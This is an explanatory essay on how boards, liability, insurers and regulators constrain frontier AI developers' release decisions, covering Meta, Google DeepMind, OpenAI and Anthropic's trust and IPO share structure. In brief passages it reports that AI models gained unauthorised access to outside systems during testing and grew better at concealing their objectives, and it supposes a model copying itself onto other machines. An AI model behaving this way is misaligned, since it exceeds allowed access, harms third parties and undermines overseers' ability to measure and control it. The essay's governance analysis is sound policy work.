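# Board Structures and Liability Insurance as Constraints on Frontier AI Developers

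## What boards, liability insurance and regulators are supposed to do

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They largely decide for themselves when a new model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the company's safety policy ordinarily make the final judgment on a risk assessment and the release plan that follows from it, according to Sharma's *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026).

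Four bodies can limit that decision. The company's board of directors can refuse a release. A court can make the company pay for harm. An insurer can charge the company more for coverage or decline to provide it. A regulator can forbid the release. Their task is to keep the company within social limits, meaning the level of risk that the public accepts through law and politics. People accept some deaths from cars and medicines because they value both, and legislatures, agencies and juries decide how many are too many. A developer acting alone makes that decision for everyone, using its own estimate of the danger.

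### Why a developer gains by releasing early

The basic difficulty is that the company collects the profit from an early release while other people bear much of the harm. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, put this into a model with two periods. A firm can release its technology in the first period, when nobody yet knows whether it is safe, or hold back and run tests that give an imperfect answer. A safe technology earns the firm a profit and gives users a benefit beyond what they pay. An unsafe one can cause a catastrophe, and the firm pays only the part of the damage for which it is liable. For a single firm without rivals, private and public interests line up only when

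(harm others bear) ÷ (harm the firm pays for) = (benefit others enjoy) ÷ (the firm's profit).

Put differently, the firm's share of the harm has to match its share of the benefit.

Some invented figures illustrate the condition. Suppose a developer can release a model today or test it for another 90 days. Releasing today earns the company an extra $1 billion in profit and gives its users an extra $3 billion in benefit. If the model has a dangerous flaw, releasing today also causes $40 billion of harm, of which the company expects to pay $2 billion. Further testing would find the flaw and let the company fix it. For society as a whole, waiting is better if the chance of a flaw is above 10 percent, because a tenth of $40 billion equals the $4 billion total gain from releasing today. For the company, waiting is better only if the chance is above 50 percent. If the chance is between 10 and 50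 percent, the company does best by releasing a model that the public would want it to hold back.

The company in this example takes a quarter of the benefit and bears a twentieth of the harm. If it were liable for a quarter of the harm, $10 billion, its threshold for waiting would fall to a 10 percent chance of harm, the same as the public's. If it were liable for all $40 billion, it would wait at any chance above 2.5 percent, and users would lose a benefit worth having. So the case for constraints doesn't justify as much delay as possible.

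Competition strengthens the incentive to release early. In the model of Choi and colleagues, whoever releases first keeps a larger share of the market, partly because early users supply data and switching products is inconvenient. Two firms may then both release early even though both would earn more if both waited. In the example, if a competitor would use the 90 days to win customers, delay might cost the developer $6 billion instead of $1 billion. Even with $10 billion of liability, the developer would then release at any chance of a flaw below 60 percent. The public gains almost nothing from the extra $5 billion, which only moves from one company to another.

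In a working paper summarised in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn similarly find that as more firms enter the race, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed rather than safety. Firms in their model may keep racing even when the expected value of winning is negative, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

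These theoretical results depend on their assumptions. Choi and colleagues also find cases in which firms wait too long, each hoping that a rival will release first and discover the dangers. But Anthropic's statements to investors fit the first account better. In its October 2026 prospectus for a planned public share sale, the company warned that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same document as a sign that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

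### One release, four constraints

Suppose the developer's testers put the chance of a dangerous flaw in the imaginary model at 20 percent, because they think it may break into strangers' computers while carrying out an ordinary task. Similar incidents have occurred in testing. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, as Mills reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). For the imaginary model, the expected harm is now $8 billion, against a total benefit of $4 billion, but the company's expected bill is only $400 million, against $1 billion of profit. The safety team wants the 90 days, but the sales team has promised delivery.

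The board can settle the matter first, because it can overrule the chief executive. Fiduciary duty, a director's legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the corporation, determines what the board may consider. Under Delaware corporate law, which governs Anthropic, the ultimate purpose of directors' decisions in an ordinary corporation is value for stockholders (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026). These directors can still refuse a dangerous release, but they have to justify the refusal by the company's long-run interest.

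The law professor Stavros Gadinis cites the 2022 sale of Twitter as an example in Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He argues that the price was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by turning it down, even if they had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to run a public forum.

A public benefit corporation, by contrast, is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit that the company names in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. The directors of such a company could therefore hold back the imaginary model because of the $8 billion, most of which would fall on strangers, but they would not have to. Under the Delaware Code's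 *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director meets the duty with any balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. A careful decision to release could pass that test as easily as a careful decision to wait.

A court acts after the harm, so it can change a company's decision only if the company considers the possible judgment beforehand. If the company's lawyers warn that judges and juries would make it pay $10 billion rather than $2 billion, its expected bill rises to $2 billion, twice the profit from early release, and the company waits. This threat deters only a company that could pay. A judgment-proof company has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, and it has too little reason to prevent that harm because its owners can lose no more than the company is worth.

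Liability insurance pays what a policyholder owes to others for harm it caused. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 percent of all payments to people with successful injury claims. An insurer covering the imaginary developer for $10 billion would expect to lose $2 billion on a release today. It would have to charge at least that much to cover a release now, but far less after 90 days of tests, so the price would push the company towards waiting. The insurer could also make the tests a condition of the policy, or refuse to cover the release at all. Refusal matters if the company needs the policy for some other reason, as it often does. Trout notes that developers can hardly sell to large businesses without general liability and cyber insurance.

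Insurance can also lead a company to take less care because someone else bears the loss, a tendency called moral hazard. If the insurer charges the same premium whether or not the company runs the tests, the company has even less reason to run them than it had without insurance. Insurers counter this by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, monitoring the policyholder, and refusing claims when the policyholder broke the terms. If these measures more than offset the moral hazard, so that harm falls, Trout calls the result a net regulatory effect.

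Directors' and officers' insurance, a separate product, pays the legal costs and settlements of a company's directors and managers. It therefore protects the people who vote on a model's release, not the people the model harms. An insurer worried about lawsuits against directors may press them to keep better records and ask harder questions, but the insurance also shields them from the cost of failing to do so. Anthropic has told investors that its costs for this cover are rising (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

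The regulator is the only one of the four that can compare the $8 billion with the $4 billion and forbid the release, whatever the company would earn. To do so, it needs a law that covers the model before release and access to the test results. It can also be wrong, because in four cases out of five the imaginary model has no flaw and the public loses 90 days of its benefits for nothing. A rule that holds back every developer at once at least removes the fear of losing customers to a rival.

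### What constrains an ordinary large firm

Shareholders in a large company can vote out its directors, sell their shares or sue. Its lenders can set conditions on their loans, and its customers can leave. Courts, insurers and regulators also constrain it. Several of these pressures are weak for a young AI company with plenty of capital.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure that gives outside investors little say. A single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, an independent trust elects most of the directors, and the shares held mainly by strategic business partners carry almost no vote. This may not make the company less safe, since investors who gain from growth might well use their votes to demand faster releases. Investors also get little information about harm to others,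 an omission that Chakravorti (2026) criticizes in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*.

Lenders can discipline a firm that needs their money. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading, so a bank worried about a model would have little influence over the company. Suppliers do have influence, but their contracts add pressure to earn revenue rather than to slow down. Anthropic had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, and some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Mills reports that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. The company could cover a short delay from its cash, but its need for revenue grows with every such contract it signs.

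Customers are a better check, within limits, because they notice when a product fails them and a developer that fixes the fault wins business from one that does not. Trout concludes from the economic literature that markets therefore do more to prevent harm to customers than harm to third parties. A client can switch developers if a coding assistant brings down its systems, but if a model still in testing copies itself onto other machines and commits crimes there, the victims may never have bought anything from the developer and so can't put pressure on it by leaving.

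Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, the largest such settlement in history, according to Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026). That amount would ruin most young firms, but it is only a little over 1 percent of $131 billion on hand. Because rich companies can pay damages, the threat of liability is more credible for moderate harms, but a judgment has to be very large to change a release date worth billions.

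Insurers lack the data to price the risk. Econofact cites reporting that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need, and adds that some developers have considered setting aside investors' money instead. A company that can pay its own losses does not have to accept an insurer's conditions. Nolan reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that Anthropic warned the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

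A company's money helps it least against a regulator that can prohibit a product. The company can pay fines from its reserves and hire lobbyists, but it cannot lawfully sell the product while the prohibition stands.

### Five questions for judging a constraint

The same five questions apply to a board, a court, an insurer or a regulator.

1. Is it independent of those who profit? A director whose wealth consists of the company's shares loses money by voting for delay. Yet under the Delaware Code, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing profit against the public benefit. An insurer that belongs to the developer raises the same doubt.

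2. Does it learn the facts in time? Courts learn them after the harm. Boards, insurers and regulators mostly depend on tests that the developer runs, and the developer may not know either. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment, roughly how far they pursue the goals their makers intend, may decline, Nolan reports.

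3. Can it act? This takes legal authority, and also money. Sharma proposes that before approving a launch, a board ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay: which computing bills continue, what the company still owes its customers, what happens to cash and pay. If the answer is a financial crisis, the board's right to pause exists mostly on paper.

4. Does it have reason to act? An insurer whose policy excludes a disaster loses nothing when the disaster happens, and Trout thinks it all but certain that existing policies exclude losses from the failure of critical infrastructure. Directors who face no penalty for approving a release, and a revolt of staff and investors for blocking one, have a reason to approve.

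5. Does its power survive being used? A board may stop one release and find itself replaced before the next. An insurer that insists on costly tests may lose the client to one that does not. Sharma would have companies write down in advance who may override a pause, record the reasons before the release goes ahead, and attach consequences to any override without authority. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes the underlying point about public benefit corporations in Ortutay's article: the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

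## Choosing who appoints and removes the directors

A board that blocks a profitable release will not block many more if the stockholders who lost money can replace the directors, as they can in an ordinary Delaware corporation. Stockholders elect the directors, usually every year, and holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove a director without giving a reason. To change the charter, which sets out these rights, the board proposes an amendment and the stockholders vote on it. The directors hire and fire the chief executive.

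Four leading developers keep this power away from outside investors, each in its own way.

| Developer | Who elects the directors | Who can remove them | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Stockholders, with the founder casting most of the votes | The founder's majority | The board and the founder's majority |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's stockholders elect Alphabet's board, which oversees the unit | Alphabet's stockholders, with two founders casting most of the votes | Alphabet |
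| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation | OpenAI, within its commitments to two state attorneys general |
| Anthropic | An independent trust elects four of seven; a share held by the co-founders decides the other three | The trust, for its four | Unclear, but probably the co-founders and employees acting together |

### Meta: a founder with most of the votes

Meta sells the public Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the Class B shares, which carry ten. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of all the stock, and every one of those shares has ten votes while everybody else's has one, the founder's part of the total vote is

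10*s* ÷ (10*s* + 1 − *s*).

This exceeds one half when *s* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 percent, so a founder can sell nine tenths of a company and still choose the whole board.

The usual defence of founder control is that a founder whom nobody can dismiss can accept short-term losses for long-term gains. Such a founder could hold back a dangerous model despite stockholders' complaints. Investors do seem willing to buy on these terms. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage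 points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the extra votes may not have caused the higher returns, because the founders who can insist on such votes are those whose companies are most sought after. The figures also measure only what stockholders earned, not harm to anyone else.

Meta's history gives grounds for criticizing founder control. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting stockholders who raised the issue at annual meetings, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Investors sometimes press for caution rather than speed, as some of Meta's did, but those stockholders lacked the votes to get it. A director who agreed with them could argue with Zuckerberg but would keep the seat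 only as long as he allowed it.

### Google DeepMind: a unit inside a listed company

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups in 2023. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns the combined unit, Google DeepMind. Alphabet's management can replace the unit's head, and stockholders do not vote on who runs it. Stockholders elect Alphabet's board, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of those votes through shares that carry ten votes each, like Zuckerberg's.

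The best argument for this arrangement is financial. Alphabet's advertising revenue could pay the unit's computing bills during a 90-day delay, so Alphabet would pass the financial test that Sharma proposes more easily than a company that depends on investors' funds.

No one in this arrangement has separate authority to block a release. Alphabet's directors also oversee search, video, cloud computing and much else, which leaves them less time for any one model's safety tests. If the head of Google DeepMind wanted to hold back a model and Alphabet's chief executive did not, the chief executive would win, perhaps without anyone outside Alphabet hearing of it. DeepMind's leaders saw this problem early and negotiated with Google for years over a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

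### OpenAI: a nonprofit parent

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped what investors could earn from it, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. That board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business itself, while the nonprofit kept some shares and did charitable work.

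The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, and they could have gone to court because OpenAI's nonprofit was about to give up control of the company. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025 under restructuring agreements that contain its commitments to the two attorneys general. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company's stock, slightly less than Microsoft's share.

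The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove them, so its control does not depend on that 26 percent. The directors must put the mission first when they make decisions about safety, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

On paper, no developer has a stronger guardian than the Foundation, but Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. Suppose the other two wanted to replace the company's directors for approving a reckless release, and a simple majority of the Foundation's board could do so. They would need six votes, including four from people who sat on the board that approved the release and would be voting to censure themselves.

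The overlap is useful because Foundation directors who attend the company's meetings learn about a dangerous model sooner than outsiders would, and the Foundation can't stop a release it hears about afterwards. But two or three shared directors could pass on this information, so the argument hardly justifies nine. The Foundation's shareholding raises further doubt about its independence, because the money for its charitable work depends on the value of the company it is supposed to restrain.

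Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, have a broader objection to what they call mission guardians, people who can override investors to serve a stated purpose. Gioino's article describes their main precedent, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee. In response, several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

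Fried sees the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman, after which the directors most concerned with safety left and Altman stayed. The sample is small, since Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had such guardians, the third being Anthropic. The cases also differ, because Unilever still owned Ben & Jerry's and could work around the independent directors, whereas the OpenAI Foundation has no owner with a right to appoint the board.

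Fried complains that the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023, so they could do investors great damage, but also that a confrontation is unlikely because Altman selected the current board. Both could prove right over a long enough period, since today's directors will have successors. Fried also expects that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreements if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. The two attorneys general therefore have a say in whether OpenAI's rules change. Investors cannot vote this protection away, but it depends on who holds the two elected offices.

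### Anthropic: the trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic tried to separate the power to appoint directors from any share in the profits. At the close of a funding round in 2023, it created a class of stock called Class T and issued it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangements are meant to insulate the trustees from financial interest in the company. Class T stock pays nothing, but it lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors. The number of these directors grew in stages, based on time and the funds Anthropic raised, until they made up a majority of the board.

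The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Lichtenberg lists the trustees who filled four of the five seats in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. All four are experienced and have no obvious reason to want a faster release, but none made a career in AI safety. This supports Mowshowitz's judgment that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

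The trustees do not approve models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore influence a release mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. Loops adds that Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask their directors to object.

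This design answers the independence question from the previous section better than the other three, because a trustee who votes for a cautious director loses no money. But people with no financial stake may also lack urgency, and the trust has been slow to use its main power. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, but the election of Jay Kreps became public only in May 2024.

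### How one empty seat can cost the trust its majority

Kreps resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. Loops sets out who had elected whom at that point:

| Electors | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Investors with preferred stock | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

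Suppose management has decided to release the imaginary model from the previous section, and the trust's directors move to delay the release for 90 days while all the other directors want to go ahead. On a full board, the trust's directors win by four votes to three. With one of their seats empty, the vote is tied at three to three. Under the charter, the chief executive breaks the tie, provided that he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter, so Dario Amodei would have decided whether to overrule his own management.

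The casting vote matters less for this motion than for measures that need the board's approval, since a tied motion ordinarily fails and the release would have gone ahead anyway. On a six-member board split three to three, the chief executive could use the casting vote to pass a measure that all three of the trust's directors opposed. To be sure of winning, those directors would need one vote from the other side.

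Directors don't always vote with the people who elected them, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's board has split this way. The trust could also have ended the problem at any time by filling the seat. Still, a single vacancy can leave the trust's directors without a majority. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its initial public offering (IPO), describes the trust's directors as a majority of the *authorized* members of the board. That guarantees the trust a majority of the seats, but the trust has to keep them filled. A charter could address this by barring major decisions while one of the trust's seats is vacant, or by letting the remaining trust-elected directors cast the missing vote.

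### What the IPO changed

Anthropic filed for its IPO on 26 October 2026. The company sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any IPO to date, and trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The filing describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
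|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the co-founders among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust (a single share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the remaining directors | No |
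| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share is held by the Founder LLC, which has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the share, so any four can outvote every other stockholder on general matters, as Wise (2026) observes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Lichtenberg explains that if the members cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders.

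Ten-vote shares like Meta's would not have kept Anthropic's co-founders in control once they gave away the stock they have pledged. Each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, by Lichtenberg's account, and another block of 846.8 million shares amounts to about 5 percent of the company. This implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, of which the co-founders own about 10 percent. At ten votes a share, they would need one eleventh of the stock for half the votes, so they would have only a narrow majority. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which would leave them with 2 percent of the stock and about 17 percent of the votes. The Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes however little stock they own, and a co-founder can give away up to 98 percent of his or her stock and keep a say in that share.

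So the co-founders can control the company while holding a small part of its profits. This is probably safer than Meta's design, because the people in control gain less from a fast release. But they would still be very rich, and most of them run the business day to day. Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests. The Reuters report in Ya Libnan contrasts this group with SpaceX, whose 2026 IPO concentrated power in Elon Musk alone.

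The IPO also ended the right of outside investors, as holders of preferred stock, to elect one director by themselves. Class F and Class A holders now vote together on all three seats that the trust does not fill, and the co-founders hold a majority of those votes. An investor who wants a dissenting director must therefore persuade either the trust or the co-founders.

A co-founder leaves the Founder LLC if they quit the company, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause. The Class F share lapses after fewer than three of the seven co-founders have been left in the LLC for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining co-founders directs the share, so if only three remained, two people would control 50.1 percent of the general vote.

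After the share lapses, the board will split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so only one group will stand for election each year, as Reuters reports in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can dismiss directors on a staggered board before their terms end only for cause, such as serious misconduct. Companies once adopted staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since dropped them because they make directors less answerable to investors. Slower replacement is an advantage for a developer that might need to refuse a profitable release, but it protects complacent directors just as well.

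The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some ordinary requirements, including having a committee of independent directors nominate board candidates. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee. This is odd because Anthropic qualifies for the exemption through a trust set up to be independent of management, but is using it to give management a part in nominations.

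### Who can override the trust

If somebody can abolish the trust, its directors have to consider that person's wishes before they block anything. Accounts of who holds this power have changed over time.

The trust's designers described three ways to change the trust arrangement in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. Until the trust gained its majority on the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on one. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe". An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, replied that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In 2024 AI Lab Watch added that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing how large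 the supermajority had to be and who held the votes. A figure of 85 percent of stockholders' voting power has circulated, but outsiders have had no way to check it.

In June 2026 Fried and Reiter still wrote that a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. On 7 October loops read the charter then in force and found no way for stockholders to override the trust without its consent. Loops inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Three weeks later Mowshowitz concluded from the IPO filing that the co-founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

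That last reading deserves the most weight because it is based on the newest document, which describes the company as publicly listed, and securities law makes Anthropic liable for misstatements in it. This reading would also explain why employees received a class of stock with voting rights only on limited matters.

Even if the 85 percent figure were right, the IPO would have moved the power towards the co-founders. If the threshold counts votes as on any general matter, the Class F share supplies 50.1 percentage points, so the co-founders would need another 34.9, or about 70 percent of the Class A vote. Everyone else combined has at most 49.9 points and could not reach 85.

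Fried prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because of this "kill switch". He argues that trustees who fear dismissal will push the company in a certain direction but will not go too far. His argument assumed that investors held the switch. If the co-founders and employees hold it, the main threat to the trust comes from executives whose release it has just stopped, rather than from investors angry about lost revenue. The executives would still need the staff's support to use the switch. Many of the staff own shares and would gain from the release, but they also know more about the model than any investor does. The executives would find it hard to punish the trust for a delay that Anthropic's own researchers supported. The trust would be much more vulnerable if it blocked a model that the staff believed was safe.

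## Setting what directors must put first and who can sue them

Investors may sue directors over lost revenue if the board holds back a profitable model, or over a fall in the share price if it releases a model that causes a disaster. People harmed by the model can sue the company, but they generally have no claim against its directors for governing it badly. A rule about what directors must put first therefore has legal force only to the extent that someone with a right to sue wants to enforce it.

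### Care, loyalty and oversight

Directors of a Delaware corporation owe it duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to gather the information reasonably available before deciding, and courts find a breach only for gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own and act in good faith. Directors who knowingly let the company break the law act in bad faith, even if they gain nothing from it.

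Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest. A judge checks only that the decision had a rational business purpose, not whether it was wise. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule* describes an April 2026 case in which the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, applied the rule to a family company whose board had suspended and then fired its chief executive. A developer's directors could presumably do the same to a chief executive who refused to accept a delayed release, but the rule equally protects directors who decide to go ahead with a release.

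Directors owe these duties to their own firm, not to the economy. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this rule in 2024 when it dismissed a suit by a Meta stockholder, who argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage Meta does to other companies because most investors own shares in many companies. An index fund therefore can't use this argument to make an AI developer's directors wait, even if it would lose more from an AI disaster than it gained from that developer's profits.

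The oversight duty, which Delaware lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 case, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks and then to heed it. A stockholder can win by proving that the board had no such system or that the directors consciously ignored its warnings. Law professor Charles Elson, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), says the original standard of "utter and complete failure" was so high that nobody expected a board to be held liable under it.

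Delaware courts treat the oversight duty as part of the duty of loyalty, which determines whether directors can be made to pay damages. Section 102(b)(7) of the state's corporation law lets a charter free directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, and most large companies have such a clause. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith, and it does not stop a judge from ordering a board to change course. Where a charter has this clause, a stockholder who wants damages from directors for a reckless release must prove bad faith, not just carelessness.

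### What Blue Bell and Boeing failed to monitor

Blue Bell Creameries makes only ice cream, so contamination was about the worst risk it faced. In 2015 it distributed ice cream tainted with listeria, which killed three people. The company recalled its products, suspended operations and raised emergency money on terms that greatly diluted the existing stockholders. One of them, Jack Marchand, sued the directors and officers on the company's behalf.

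The Court of Chancery dismissed the case because Blue Bell had food safety programs, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in 2019. Wachtell Lipton (2019), a law firm that advises boards, quotes the Supreme Court as saying the company had "nominally complied" with federal rules. Managers' compliance did not excuse the board, which had no committee overseeing food safety and never asked about it. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports the holding that a judge may infer bad faith if the board made no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation".

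Boeing's board faced a similar claim after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Stockholders alleged that the directors had no adequate system for reporting on airplane safety and had ignored the warning from the first crash. Mondaq (2021) quotes Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn calling oversight claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" on which to win a judgment. JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* reports that Zurn still let the case proceed, concluding that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability.

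The Boeing case settled for the amount in that title. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, because the stockholders had sued on the company's behalf. The victims' families had to bring their own claims against the company.

Blue Bell paid about $19 million in federal penalties, and its former chief executive pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and paid a fine. A separate lawsuit over the outbreak settled for $60 million in 2020. Marchand's case did not settle, and in February 2026, after Marchand had died, it became the first oversight claim to reach trial. When the hearings ended in late March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony about the company's system for reporting red flags had drawn some skepticism from the court.

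Other boards have settled. Bloomberg Law puts the settlement over drug distributor Cencora's opioid shipments at $111 million, and the one over Meta's Cambridge Analytica data scandal at $190 million. In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place the Boeing ruling in a series of cases in which a "corporate trauma" over product safety exposed independent directors to personal liability. Companies therefore have reason to take the threat seriously, but directors can easily protect themselves. Wachtell Lipton (2026), summarising a 2026 Chancery decision, advise that liability is rare where board committees receive reports on the most critical risks, respond to them and document what they did.

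Suppose the board of our imaginary developer receives the test report showing a 20 percent chance of a dangerous flaw. The directors question the testers for an afternoon, record the discussion and vote to release the model. They have probably met the oversight duty, though the expected harm is still $8 billion. A board that never asked for the report would be much more likely to have breached it. The duty helps ensure that directors hear bad news, but it does little to control how they act on it.

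Directors' duty to monitor may also fit AI less well than food or aircraft. The Blue Bell holding concerned compliance, and federal rules already covered ice cream plants. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risk. A developer's directors could argue that an untested model is a business risk unless a law requires testing, so safety legislation would strengthen stockholders' suits as well as regulators' powers.

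Stockholders also need evidence of what the directors knew. Delaware recently narrowed stockholders' access to internal documents because oversight claims were increasing and some prominent companies had left for other states. Texas, one of the states competing for these companies, presumes by statute that directors act in good faith.

### What public benefit status adds

Almost nobody can legally enforce the balance that directors of a public benefit corporation must strike. The directors have to weigh the interests of someone whose computer the hypothetical model broke into, but under the Delaware Code they owe that person no duty, so the victim can't sue them for weighing those interests badly.

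Stockholders can sue, but they are unlikely to collect damages. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director who has no conflict of interest but fails to balance the required interests properly has not acted in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of section 102(b)(7). If the charter has the usual clause limiting directors' liability, the director therefore owes no damages. The stockholders' best hope is a court order changing the decision, which they would need before the release.

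They must also own enough stock, individually or together. As of August 2026, the minimum for a company without listed shares was 2 percent of the outstanding shares. For a listed company, it was 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever was less. A company worth $1.5 trillion, slightly more than Anthropic at its IPO price, gives these results:

- Before listing: 2% × $1.5 trillion = $30 billion.
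- After listing: the lesser of $30 billion and $2 million = $2 million.

Listing makes the minimum stake needed to bring such a suit 15,000 times smaller. At Anthropic's IPO price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. Before the IPO, none of the company's co-founders could have sued alone, because each owned less than 2 percent of the stock.

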